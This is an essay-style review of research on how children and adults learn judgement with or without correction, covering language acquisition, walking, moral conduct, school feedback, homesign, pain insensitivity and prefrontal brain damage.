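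Ann Kruger (1992) tested the claim about peers more directly in *The Effect of Peer and Adult-Child Transactive Discussions on Moral Reasoning*. Forty-eight girls, averaging eight and a half years old, discussed moral dilemmas with either their mother or another girl their age. Those who talked with another girl later reasoned at a more advanced level. They had also responded more actively to each other's arguments, which fits Piaget's explanation. But the study was small, included no boys and covered a few conversations rather than years of living with parents and friends.

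In *Family Interactions and the Development of Moral Reasoning*, Walker and Taylor (1991) followed 63 families for two years. Children's moral reasoning developed most when parents asked for their children's opinions and checked that they had understood them, and least when parents lectured or challenged their children directly. The study does not establish that these conversations caused the difference, since a thoughtful child may also make her parents more inclined to ask. If the conversations did cause it, parents can contribute to the moral development that Piaget credited to peers, as long as they leave part of the judging to the child.

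## How much parents and teachers correct

Researchers can count how often parents correct children rather than leaving them to judge for themselves. They have counted most carefully for grammar, because a mathematical proof once seemed to show that children could not learn a language without being corrected.

### Gold's theorem and the search for corrections

In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), the computer scientist E. Mark Gold imagined a learner that hears sentences of a language and guesses after each one which language it is. The learner succeeds if it eventually reaches the right guess and keeps it. Suppose the language could be any finite set of sentences, or one infinite set that contains them all. A learner that guesses only the sentences it has heard so far will never arrive at the infinite language. A learner that switches to the infinite language at some point may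 be wrong, since the sentences so far could be the whole of a finite language, and nothing it hears later will correct it. Gold proved that no strategy avoids both failures. A learner can avoid them if it also gets negative evidence, which is information about which strings of words are not sentences, because one such string rules out a language that is too large. Johnson (2004) describes how rationalists use the theorem to argue that if children get no negative evidence, an innate ability specific to language must keep them from guessing too large a language. He adds that views differ about what the theorem shows. Its standard is stricter than the one applied to children, because the learner must be certain to succeed whatever order the sentences come in.

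Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon (1970) looked for negative evidence in transcripts of three American children talking with their parents. They found that a parent's approval depended on whether the child had said something true, and hardly at all on grammar. When Eve said of her mother "He a girl", her mother agreed. When Sarah said "There's the animal farmhouse", which is grammatical, her mother objected because the building was a lighthouse. The parents also seemed to understand badly formed utterances about as well as well-formed ones, so the children gained little by speaking correctly.

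Kathy Hirsh-Pasek, Rebecca Treiman and Maita Schneiderman (1984) recorded 40 mothers with children aged two to five and also found that the mothers' open approval did not depend on whether a sentence was well-formed. They then counted how often a mother repeated what her child had just said, often with a change. Mothers of two-year-olds repeated 21 per cent of ill-formed sentences and 12 per cent of well-formed ones. With older children there was no reliable difference.

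In *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence* (2003), Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark followed five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French. They counted reformulations, in which an adult expresses the child's meaning in the conventional form. According to *Conversation et Reformulation dans l'Acquisition du Langage*, adults reformulated 40 to 60 per cent of the errors children made before the age of three and a half, including errors of pronunciation, word choice and syntax. In one exchange a two-year-old said that a lorry had "neus". The mother agreed that it had "pneus", the French word for tyres, and the child repeated the word correctly. Chouinard and Clark argue that because the adult changes only the form, the child can infer that the adult is correcting her and can see which part was wrong.

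In *Of Mouses and Mans*, Waller, Yurovsky and Nozari (2024) list earlier studies with reformulation rates ranging from 15 per cent of errors to almost half. They note that samples in this research have been small, in one case a single child. In their own analysis of 227 children's irregular plurals, such as "mice", parents reformulated relatively few errors. The rates probably differ partly because the studies counted different kinds of reply to children of different ages.

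### How many repetitions a child would need

Even a parent who responds often may tell the child little about her mistakes. Nikolaus, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Annotation of Grammaticality in Child-Caregiver Conversations*, classified 4,200 utterances by children aged two to five. They judged 2,219 grammatical, 1,333 ungrammatical and the rest ambiguous, so about 38 per cent of the clear cases contained an error. If mothers repeat ill-formed and well-formed sentences at the rates from 1984, hearing a repetition should raise a child's estimate of the chance that she made a mistake from 38 per cent to 51 per cent, which is about even odds.

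In *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, Marcus (1993) calculated that a child relying on what he called noisy feedback would have to say the same sentence more than 85 times to be reasonably sure that it was wrong, and children do not repeat their mistakes word for word nearly that often. He also objected that no single kind of noisy feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of error.

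A slightly different calculation gives a similar number. Suppose a child thinks a sentence is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each time her mother repeats it, the odds that it is wrong are multiplied by 0.21/0.12, or 1.75. Each time her mother replies in another way, they are multiplied by 0.79/0.88, or about 0.90. If the sentence is wrong, her mother will repeat it about 21 times in 100 attempts, which brings the odds to roughly 25 to 1. The child reaches 19 to 1, or 95 per cent certainty, after about 90 attempts.

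The answer depends heavily on the rates. If parents reformulated half of all errors and restated 20 per cent of correct sentences, about 13 attempts would be enough. It depends even more on what the child counts as the same mistake. Nikolaus and colleagues found 342 missing or wrong determiners, such as "Blue wheel" for "a blue wheel", in their 4,200 utterances. A child who treated all of these as one mistake would make it 90 times in about 1,100 utterances, which is not much talk for a three-year-old. Marcus could fairly reply that a child who already sorts her sentences by the rule they break has done much of the learning herself. But every learner has to generalise somehow, and it would be odd if children generalised from the sentences they hear but not from the replies they get.

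A reformulation also gives a child more information than a yes or a no. A parent who answers "Yes, a blue wheel" has supplied a label. It is less clear whether children use it. Matthew Saxton (1997) taught children invented verbs, such as "pell" with the past tense "pold", and they learned better when they heard the right form straight after their own mistake. But these were lessons, where the children's attention was on the words. According to Waller and colleagues, children in ordinary conversation rarely used a reformulation to correct themselves on the spot. In two experiments with 56 and 99 children aged three and four, they compared correction after a mistake with hearing the right form first. Correction did not always help, and it was never the better of the two.

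### Corrections that nobody intends

Parents also react to errors without meaning to teach. *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* (Fourtassi, 2026) gives the example of a child who says "Need some milk", hears "Hm?" and tries again with "I need some milk". *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors* (Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi, 2023) found, in a large collection of transcripts, that parents were more likely to ask for clarification after an ungrammatical utterance and to say something like "okay" after a grammatical one. Children's next attempts after such a request also tended to be more grammatical. *Communicative Feedback in language acquisition* explains such feedback as a by-product of two people trying to understand each other.

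Recordings can't show that these replies cause the improvement, because the same child also hears thousands of correct sentences, and no one could ethically withhold one kind of reply from her for years. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, used small language models in place of children. They first trained each model to predict what adults say to children. They then trained a second program on real conversations to estimate how a parent would respond to a given utterance, and used its estimates to reward the first model's utterances. The table gives the change in the share of grammatical utterances, in percentage points, compared with models given only the first stage of training. That stage used a million words for one version and ten million for the other.

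| Response rewarded | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Parent reuses the child's sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Parent does not need to ask for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Parent acknowledges the utterance | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Parent stays on the child's topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |
| Parent responds warmly | −3.8 | −3.1 |

The small gains from acknowledgement could be due to chance. Replies that reused the child's sentence structure helped most, as when a parent answers "I eat" with "Mommy eats too", probably because competent speakers find it easier to reuse the structure of a well-formed sentence. Warmth made the models' output longer but less grammatical.

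Liu and colleagues suggest that parents stay on topic, close to the child's meaning, partly because they are rewording her mistakes. Since mistakes would then bring attention, a learner that treats attention as a reward would make more of them, while one that compares the parent's sentence with its own would make fewer.

None of the rewards based on parents' behaviour improved the models' scores on tests where they had to pick the correct one of two similar sentences. Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2026), in *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, had found the same result when they rewarded only the absence of clarification requests. An artificial reward that directly targeted grammatical errors did raise the scores, so the models could learn more than parents' reactions taught them. The models also received a reward for every utterance they produced,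 which no child does. The experiments show that parents' ordinary replies contain usable information about grammar, but may overstate how much a child can learn from it.

Children can also correct themselves by listening. MacWhinney lists several ways they can recover from errors without a corrector, including competition, in which "went" gradually displaces "goed" because the child keeps hearing it. Ramscar and colleagues (2013) propose that a child who expects to hear "mouses" and keeps hearing "mice" learns from the mismatch. Their model made the unusual prediction that practising regular plurals such as "rats" would make younger children say "mouses" more often and older children less often. Their experiment found this pattern in four-year-olds and six-year-olds. Prediction errors from ordinary speech are therefore a plausible substitute for negative evidence.

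Evidence from outside the Western middle class also suggests that children need little correction of their speech. Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson (2020) made day-long recordings of ten children under about three in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico. Adults seldom spoke to the children directly, so they can't have corrected them much, yet the children babbled, spoke their first words and began to combine words at about the usual ages. These milestones are coarse and provide little evidence about later grammar.

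### Steps and falls

A toddler who puts a foot down badly feels the result immediately, usually without anyone commenting. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Karen Adolph and colleagues filmed infants aged 12 to 19 months at free play. The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour, or one fall for every 139 steps. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* cites an estimate of about 9,000 steps a day, which would mean about 65 falls at that rate. In the 2012 study, infants with more walking experience took more steps and fell less. *How do novice and improver walkers move in their home environments?* reports the same decline in falls from videos made in families' homes.

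Infants do not seem to respond to falls as a reinforcement learner responds to penalties. In *The Impact of Errors in Infant Development*, Danyang Han and Adolph (2021) examined 563 falls by 138 infants. The infants fussed after only 4 per cent of the falls, and their caregivers showed concern after 8 per cent. Most infants were playing again within seconds. They did not walk less afterwards or avoid the objects and raised surfaces involved in the fall. Han and Adolph think that infants benefit from shrugging off their mistakes, because a skill that takes so many attempts would be harder to learn if each failure discouraged the next attempt.

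That finding counts against the idea that falls teach infants by punishing them, but it leaves open whether the sensations of tipping over, which come well before the landing, help an infant adjust her balance. She can get better at predicting where her weight will go without finding her errors unpleasant. The study looked at what infants did after a fall, not at the small changes in posture that might show whether they were learning in this way.

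Parents sometimes advise infants on where to walk, and by 18 months infants decide for themselves whether to follow that advice. Catherine Tamis-LeMonda, Adolph and colleagues (2008) found out which slopes each infant could walk down, then had the mothers encourage or discourage their infants at the top. The infants ignored encouragement on slopes that were plainly too steep for them and warnings on slopes that were plainly safe. They followed their mothers' advice only when they could not be sure. They had learned, mostly from practice, when to rely on their own judgement and when advice would help.

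### Hitting, seating and sharing

Parents comment on conduct far more than on walking. Martin Hoffman, reviewing home observations in *Empathy and Moral Development* (2000), estimated that parents press a young child to change what she is doing every six to nine minutes, or about 50 times a day. A child does many more than 50 things a day, but this is still far more correction than parents give for grammar, which they seldom correct openly.

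Larry Nucci and Elliot Turiel (1978) observed how adults and children in American preschools responded when a child broke a rule. Both responded when one child hit another or took a toy, but usually only the adults responded when a child broke a convention, such as where to sit for a snack. Judith Smetana (1984) observed a similar pattern among toddlers in day care. When one toddler harmed another, the victim cried or protested and adults talked about the harm, but adults responded to breaches of convention by giving orders or mentioning the rule.

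These observations offer one explanation of how the children Smetana interviewed could tell moral wrongs from broken conventions. When a child hits someone, the victim reacts even if no adult is looking. Sitting in the wrong place harms nobody, so a child could do it for years without discovering it was wrong unless someone told her. The observations do not establish that children learn the distinction this way. Adults may respond differently to the two kinds of wrong because the child already understands one better than the other.

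*How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* (Sheina Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2017) reviews 58 publications on hunter-gatherer societies, where many skills have visible results and there is little or no schooling. Parents take infants along on foraging trips and give them small versions of tools. From early childhood, children spend much of their time in mixed-age playgroups, where they learn by playing, watching and joining in. Most can collect food competently by the end of middle childhood. Adults start to teach them directly when they reach adolescence, and mainly teach hard skills, such as hunting large animals and making complicated tools.

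In *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Social and Gender Norms?* (2018), the same researchers reviewed 77 publications and found a different order for social rules. They concluded that adults actively teach sharing from infancy. Children then practise cooperation in their playgroups, where adults often leave them alone on purpose, perhaps to teach them independence. The difference in teaching fits the difference in consequences, since a child can tell from an empty basket that she has gathered badly, but can't tell from a full one that she was wrong to keep it for herself. Ethnographers define teaching differently, however, and may miss corrections as brief as a glance or a joke, so the reviews are a better guide to who teaches what than to how often.

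### Praise and blame as messages

The language models that Liu and colleagues studied could only treat a parent's response as a quantity to increase. People seem to use praise and blame differently, at least when they teach. Mark Ho and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked adults to train a simulated learner, such as a dog that had to follow a path to a door. Many rewarded steps in the right direction so generously that a learner built to maximise reward would never have reached the goal.

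Suppose a teacher wants a dog to walk to a door, and gives it 2 points for each step forward and takes away 1 for each step back. A dog that walks the five steps to the door earns 10 points and the lesson ends. A dog that steps forward and back 50 times earns 50 points and can carry on. A learner that only maximises points therefore does better by stepping back and forth, though one that considers what the teacher wants can tell that it should go to the door. Ho and colleagues concluded that people strongly tend to use reward and punishment to communicate, even when this teaches a reward-maximising learner badly.

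Their experiments concerned adult teachers, so they do not show that children take praise this way, though adults would probably not persist with a method that failed on most of the learners they meet. George Barker and Sandra Graham (1987) tested children directly, showing them films of two pupils who solved the same problem. The teacher praised one pupil and responded neutrally to the other. Children of four and five thought the praised pupil was cleverer. Children of 11 and 12 tended to think the opposite, apparently because they reasoned that a teacher praises an easy success only when she did not expect it.

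The older children interpreted the praise by considering what the teacher believed, much as the preschoolers with the squeaking toy considered why an adult had stopped her demonstration. Children who interpret corrections this way can learn a lot from a few of them, but they can also misread a correction, causing it to fail or backfire.

### Feedback at school

Teachers correct more systematically than parents do, so schools give a better idea of what correction can achieve. In *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi (1996) pooled 607 effects from schools, workplaces and laboratories, based on 23,663 observations. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but it lowered performance in more than a third of the comparisons. They proposed that feedback works when it directs attention to the task, and that it helps less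 or does harm when it directs attention to the self, as when a pupil starts to worry about how clever she looks.

*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Benedikt Wisniewski, Klaus Zierer and John Hattie, 2020) combined 435 studies of education and found that feedback had an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen pupil who gets feedback outperforms one who does not about 63 per cent of the time. Rewards and punishments brought a benefit of 0.24 and ordinary correction 0.46, while feedback that also explained the task, the method and how pupils could monitor their own work brought 0.99. We would expect this ordering from Turing's limit on the information in a reward. The evidence is weaker than these differences make it look, because the comparison is between different studies, and teachers who give rich feedback may also teach better in other ways.

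Both reviews mostly measured performance on the kind of task the feedback addressed. A pupil can do well on such a test by following her teacher's advice and still be unable to tell whether her next essay is good.

In *Formative Assessment and the Design of Instructional Systems* (1989), Royce Sadler observed that pupils often fail to improve even when their teachers' judgements are accurate. He argued that to improve, a pupil must know the standard she is aiming for, compare her own work with it, and do something that narrows the gap. She must be able to do all of this while she is working, because she gets a mark only after the essay is finished. In his view, teaching succeeds when she moves from feedback, which comes from someone else, to self-monitoring, in which she produces the same information herself.

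Experienced teachers can recognise good work without being able to write down what makes it good, so Sadler recommended that pupils study examples of different quality, practise judging other pupils' work, and discuss their judgements with a teacher. A list of criteria would not be enough, because the criteria interact. For example, a teacher may forgive a loose structure in a lively essay but not in a dull one. Pupils learn such trade-offs only by making many judgements and comparing them with those of someone who knows the subject.

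Sadler did not test his argument with an experiment. Kit Double, Joshua McGrane and Therese Hopfenbeck (2020) combined 54 studies of peer assessment, in which pupils judge each other's work. Pupils who took part outperformed those who had no assessment by 0.31 standard deviations, and those assessed only by their teacher by 0.28. This supports Sadler's recommendation, but pupils in such studies both give and receive judgements, so it is hard to say how much they gain from judging.

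### What a corrector adds to consequences

Correctors are most useful when right and wrong actions have the same consequences apart from other people's reactions. A child who says "mouses" still gets her meaning across, and a child who keeps a full basket of food to herself still eats. Other people set the standard in such cases, so a child can learn it only from them, either by being corrected or by observing what they do. Gravity sets the standard for walking, so parents have little to add. Correctors also help when a mistake has real consequences that are too rare or too late to learn from, such as a crash that happens only once in every thousand times a driver leaves too small a gap. They can also point out which part of an action went wrong, which is often unclear from the consequence alone.

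Parents and teachers leave nearly all the detail out of their corrections. A parent can't specify how a toddler should shift her weight, nor can a teacher specify how a pupil should weigh a lively style against a loose structure when judging an essay the teacher hasn't seen. Parents and teachers also miss most occasions for correction, and some of the corrections they do make are wrong.

Counts of corrections support the claim that parents and teachers correct only part of what a learner does, but they are a poor measure of how much those adults taught her. Two-year-olds may hear a better version of between a seventh and a half of their faulty sentences, and a child who hears one reason for not hitting can use it for life. The learner applies the standard on her own, extends it to new cases and, if Sadler is right, eventually takes over the teacher's part of the work. Her competence is good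 evidence that people can judge without being told each time whether they are right, but much weaker evidence that they could have acquired their standards without help.

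## Cases in which a corrector or an inner signal is missing

Deafness, rare mutations and brain injuries sometimes remove one source of feedback and leave most of the others in place. Researchers can use these cases to study how judgement develops, since they could not ethically raise children without correction or pain to find out.

### Deaf children who invent their own signs

Some deaf children grow up in hearing families that know no sign language. They can't hear enough speech to learn it, and *Creating a communication system from scratch* notes that even intensive speech lessons don't change this. They therefore have no language to copy and nobody to correct their sentences. They still communicate, using their own gestures, which researchers call homesign.

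In *Spontaneous Sign Systems Created by Deaf Children in Two Cultures* (1998), Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander compared the homesign of four American and four Chinese deaf children. Both groups combined gestures in a consistent order and tended to indicate the thing affected before the action, as in "snack eat". The American and Chinese children ordered their gestures more like each other than like their own mothers, so they can't simply have copied their mothers.

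Kita, Brentari and Goldin-Meadow (2025), in *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology*, compared how homesigning children and their hearing mothers used two handshapes, a pointing finger and a flat hand. They conclude that children can create a set of distinct forms, like the separate sounds of a spoken language, without an adult model. According to *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts*, adult homesigners also mark whether someone caused an event, as users of established sign languages do.

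These children still get some feedback, because they can see whether people understand them. *The relevance of words and the language/communication divide* describes how a child changes or abandons a gesture that fails. But Emily Carrigan and Marie Coppola found in *Successful Communication Does Not Drive Language Development* (2017) that mothers understood their adult children's homesign rather badly, and worse than Deaf users of American Sign Language who had never met the homesigners. If the mothers' understanding had shaped the homesign, they should have understood it best. Most of its structure therefore probably came from the homesigners themselves.

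Homesign also has gaps. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues tested four adult Nicaraguan homesigners for *Number Without a Language Model* (2011). All four had jobs and handled money. They held up fingers to show how many things there were, but with more than three things, the number of fingers was often only roughly right. Hearing children learn a fixed list of number words from other people, and no homesigner seems to have invented an equivalent.

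Adult homesigners are sociable and show none of the difficulties associated with autism, but *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports that watching other people does not teach them that somebody can believe something untrue. They can watch a man look in the wrong drawer for his keys without seeing his belief that the keys are there. Homesigners also lack most formal schooling, so the missing language may not fully explain this gap.

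### What a community of peers added

Deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other before the 1970s. A school in Managua had 25 deaf pupils in 1974. By 1983 it had 251, according to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*. *Community interactions and phonemic inventories in emerging sign languages* puts the total at more than 400 once the city's vocational school for deaf adolescents is included.

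The teachers taught lip-reading in Spanish and had no sign language to teach. *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* describes how the pupils, who were allowed to sign outside lessons, settled on shared signs on the school bus and in the playground. These signs became Nicaraguan Sign Language.

In *Children Creating Core Properties of Language* (2004), Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek asked signers from different generations to retell a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a street. Hearing Nicaraguans showed the rolling and the descent in one gesture, and the earliest pupils mostly did the same. Pupils who arrived later usually made one sign for "roll" and another for "down". Separate signs are more useful because a signer can combine each with other signs, for instance to describe something that rolls up. The later pupils had gone beyond the signing they learned from.

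A second change happened in the same way. *From Seed to System* traces how a furrowed brow came to mark questions such as "who" and "where". It became the dominant marker only among the second group of pupils, who had learned from the first group and from each other.

A homesigner's relatives rarely reply in her system of signs, whereas the pupils in Managua used each other's signs every day. They could copy one another and test whether a sign was understood. None of them knew the correct signs, because none had been established yet. The pupils therefore learned without a competent corrector, though they depended heavily on other people.

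Peers could also help adults. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) found that many of the oldest signers did badly on tests of false belief. About two years later they used more signs for knowing and thinking, and did better on the tests.

### Growing up without pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain lack an evolved signal for judging actions. In one form, mutations in the SCN9A gene stop the pain nerves from working but leave intelligence normal.

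*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl with this form. At six months she injured her fingers by biting them while teething, and showed no distress. She scraped her feet when she learned to walk, and bit her tongue until it ulcerated. At four she broke a bone in her foot. Because she felt no pain, doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection, and weeks passed before anyone took an X-ray. By the time she was five, adults had used teaching and reasoning to get her to stop biting her fingers. The sight of blood also upsets her, which may give her a little of the protection that pain would.

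In other cases, teaching came too late or achieved less. *Neglected painless wounds in a child with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Akhaddar and Malih, 2014) describes a 13-year-old boy with normal mental development who had lost a toe and part of a finger. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* describes a boy with normal comprehension who banged his head and fractured his skull several times. The four-year-old in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain without Anhidrosis* had pulled out his own milk teeth. These children could see and touch the damage, and had adults to tell them to stop.

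A parent can forbid finger-biting because she can see it and name it. Pain also corrects many small actions that nobody would think to mention, such as putting weight on a sprained ankle. *Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal injuries in children* notes that joint and bone injuries in children who do not feel pain normally usually follow minor knocks that go unrecognised. To replace pain, a parent would have to notice each knock and know how serious it was.

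In *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993, with Philip Yancey), the surgeon Paul Brand describes trying to build a substitute for pain to protect leprosy patients who had lost the feeling in their hands and feet. His team put pressure sensors in gloves and shoes, which set off a sound or a light when the pressure became dangerous. Patients often ignored these warnings, so the team switched to electric shocks. When patients wanted to do something that would cause a shock, they turned the device off first and turned it on again afterwards. The warnings were accurate, but patients could choose not to receive them, which nobody can do with ordinary pain.

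The death rate for one form of congenital insensitivity to pain is hard to interpret as evidence that pain is indispensable, because children with this form also have other impairments. They can't sweat, and nearly 20 per cent once died before the age of three, according to *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis*. But children who can't sweat can die of overheating. Labib, Berdai and colleagues (2011), in *Congenital insensitivity to pain with anhydrosis*, report that intellectual disability is usual in this form, and *Case Study of a Rare Genetic Disorder* reports that the sense of temperature is also lost. Cases with normal intelligence are therefore better evidence, though doctors are more likely to publish the severe ones.

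Outcomes have improved with early diagnosis and close supervision, so watchful adults can do part of what pain does. The British girl also learned to walk, and her thinking developed normally. Pain seems necessary for keeping a body intact without constant supervision, but not for learning in general.

### Adults whose judgement fails

Pain is only one input to a person's evaluation of her actions. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, seems to affect the evaluation itself. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reviews decades of work on patients with this damage.

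The best-known modern case is a man called EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. He had been responsible at work and at home until surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was 35. Afterwards he lost jobs because he was unreliable, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, divorced, married again briefly and moved in with his parents. He still did well on nearly every standard test of intelligence, language and attention.

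Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed the Iowa gambling task to detect in the laboratory what those tests missed. A player chooses 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Each card wins money, and some also bring a loss. She doesn't know how the decks differ or when the game will end. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the cards, which give these results for the first ten in each deck:

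| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

*The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) summarises a 1997 experiment that compared ten healthy people with six patients and measured how much they sweated, a sign of emotional arousal. Before the healthy players could explain which decks were good, they had begun to prefer those decks and to sweat when about to choose from a bad one. The patients sweated after wins and losses but not before risky choices, and they kept choosing from the bad decks, several of them even after working out which decks were bad.

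Damasio explains this with somatic markers, which are feelings a person has learned to associate with an action's expected results. In reinforcement learning terms, the patients received the reward but did not form a value function from it that could guide their choices. A driver with this problem might be frightened when her car ran wide, know why it had happened, and still approach the next bend just as fast.

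### Objections to the gambling task

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that healthy players choose well before they know why. The original experimenters had asked only broad questions, such as what the player knew about the game. Maia and McClelland gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire after the first 20 cards and every ten cards after that, asking them to rate the decks and estimate their wins and losses. By card 20, most students already knew which decks had served them best. Almost everyone who chose well could give an adequate reason, and the students' knowledge was more reliable than their behaviour.

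This removes the evidence that unconscious feelings guide healthy players. Bechara and colleagues reply that their hypothesis is about emotion, whether conscious or not, and that it rests mainly on evidence from patients who know what to do but fail to do it. Maia and McClelland acknowledge that the questionnaire can't show that the students acted on the knowledge they reported.

A second objection concerns the order of the cards. Deck B pays $100 on each of its first eight cards, so a player is $800 ahead after turning them over. On the ninth card she wins another $100 but loses $1,250, which leaves her $350 down. The patients may therefore learn normally at first and then fail to give up a deck that paid well early on. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. The patients then played about as well as healthy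 people.

Bechara and colleagues answer that giving up a rewarded choice requires an emotional "stop" signal. But a patient with no emotional guidance should also have struggled to learn which of the shuffled decks were bad. The experiment suggests a narrower fault, in which a patient can form a first evaluation but has trouble changing it, even when she can say it is out of date.

The sweating is ambiguous too, because it may reflect uncertainty instead of a warning. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment in which the good decks had the most variable results, and people sweated more before choosing them. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* found no support for somatic markers in several tests. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people played well although their sweating did not differ between the decks.

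The link between this part of the brain and poor decisions is better supported than Damasio's explanation of it. Schneider and Koenigs cite a study of 344 patients in which poor performance on the task was most strongly associated with damage to this region. Other experiments found that such patients have inconsistent preferences, for instance choosing X over Y and Y over Z, but Z over X. They also kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it. One study found that they could still learn which of two hand movements brought greater rewards, so the damage does not destroy all ability to evaluate options.

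### Sutskever's patient

Sutskever told Patel about a patient who had suffered a stroke or an accident. As Sutskever remembered the case, the man spoke well and could solve puzzles, but he felt no emotion, took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

Sutskever did not name the patient he described, but EVR is the closest match among the well-known cases. EVR went bankrupt and did well on tests, and Eslinger and Damasio reported that he could take hours to choose a restaurant, comparing seating plans and menus. His brain damage came from a tumour and the operation to remove it. Sutskever's detail about socks does not appear in the usual accounts of EVR, but it is minor.

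The claim that the man felt nothing is more important, because Sutskever uses it to link emotions to the value function. Schneider and Koenigs describe patients who have blunted feelings but are also irritable and easily frustrated. One study found that patients' moods responded normally to events in the laboratory and that they had more negative feelings in general. If some patients feel anger and sadness and still decide badly, the loss of emotion can't be the whole explanation.

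EVR had 35 years to develop his judgement before he lost the use of it. His case shows that knowledge and intelligence are not enough for good decisions, but not whether he would have acquired that knowledge without a working evaluator.

### Damage in early childhood

Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two people who suffered the damage before they had learned any social rules. A vehicle ran over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons removed a tumour from the other when he was three months old. Both grew up in stable homes with attentive, college-educated parents, and their siblings developed normally.

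The girl seemed to recover within days. When she was three, her parents noticed that she hardly responded to verbal or physical punishment. She later stole, lied constantly and attacked people, and programmes that rewarded good behaviour did not help. The boy had milder difficulties until he left school and lost the structure it had given his days. He then ran up debts, stole and threatened people. By their early twenties, neither could keep a job, and neither showed guilt.

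Both patients had normal intelligence, and both failed the gambling task as people injured in adulthood do. They sweated at a sudden loud noise but not before a risky choice. People injured as adults can usually still say what a person ought to do, but these two also reasoned poorly about moral problems on paper. Asked whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife, they thought mainly about avoiding punishment, as children of about ten do. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the two may never have learned what a person ought to do.

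*Arrested development* (Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues, 2014) compared patients whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex was damaged in childhood with patients injured as adults. Participants judged 50 imagined actions, some of which broke a moral rule for selfish reasons, such as harming an annoying boss (University of Iowa, *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency*, 2014). Patients injured as adults rarely approved of the selfish actions. Those injured in childhood approved of them more often, and those injured before the age of five did so most.

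Those injured in childhood still accepted most actions that helped others and had little downside, such as lying to save people from harm. So they seem to care about other people's welfare but give it too little weight against their own interests. Taber-Thomas and colleagues think this part of the brain lets a child learn from early experience that selfish acts are unpleasant. For example, when she grabs a toy, the other child protests and perhaps a parent objects, and she comes to dislike the idea of grabbing. If the protest doesn't change how she feels about grabbing, more protests may not help.

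The gradient by age at injury makes the result more convincing than two case histories alone. But the participants answered questions about imagined situations, and researchers cannot assign brain injuries at random. An early injury also leaves more years in which problems at school and in friendships can develop.

### How much the cases can support

Anderson and colleagues had only two patients with early damage. Even if only 22 per cent of children with such damage developed in this way, two chosen at random would both do so about one time in 20. These two were not chosen at random, since researchers are more likely to hear of someone whose behaviour causes trouble. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* describes a similar outcome in another patient, and notes that such problems may become apparent only later in life, so a child who seems well at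 six may still develop them.

The damage also rarely affects only one function. One of the two patients had injuries on both sides of the brain. The other had injuries only on the right, but they extended well beyond the ventromedial region. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* discusses the possibility that a small early injury to this region alters much of the brain, because distant areas need signals from it to develop normally. The patients may also have had trouble restraining themselves, in which case they might have evaluated an action correctly and still been unable to stop.

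Compensation, by contrast, can hide effects, because a person who finds a substitute can do fairly well without a source of feedback that matters a great deal to everyone else. A homesigner uses her relatives' reactions in place of a teacher, and the British girl uses the sight of blood in place of pain. Anderson and colleagues were struck by how little their two patients had compensated. Even children who lose the entire left half of the cerebral cortex early in life seem to end up with smaller problems in language than these two had in their social lives.

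These cases suggest that teachers are easier to replace than inner signals. Deaf children created much of a language without a teacher, but attentive parents could not fully make up for a child's inability to feel pain or for early brain damage. The comparison is uneven because it sets language against physical safety and moral conduct. The deaf children's parents still corrected their other behaviour, and none of these cases involves a child whom nobody corrected. The evidence that correction needs a working evaluator in the learner is therefore moderately strong, at least for social conduct. There is much weaker evidence that a learner with such an evaluator could manage without correction.

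## Professionals who rarely learn whether they were right

Most professionals have healthy brains, ordinary feelings and years of education, but many seldom find out how their decisions turned out. A hiring manager never sees how the applicants he rejected would have done. An analyst who predicts a war within ten years may have changed jobs before anyone can check. If people can improve their judgement without being told whether they were right or seeing the results, these professionals should still get better with experience.

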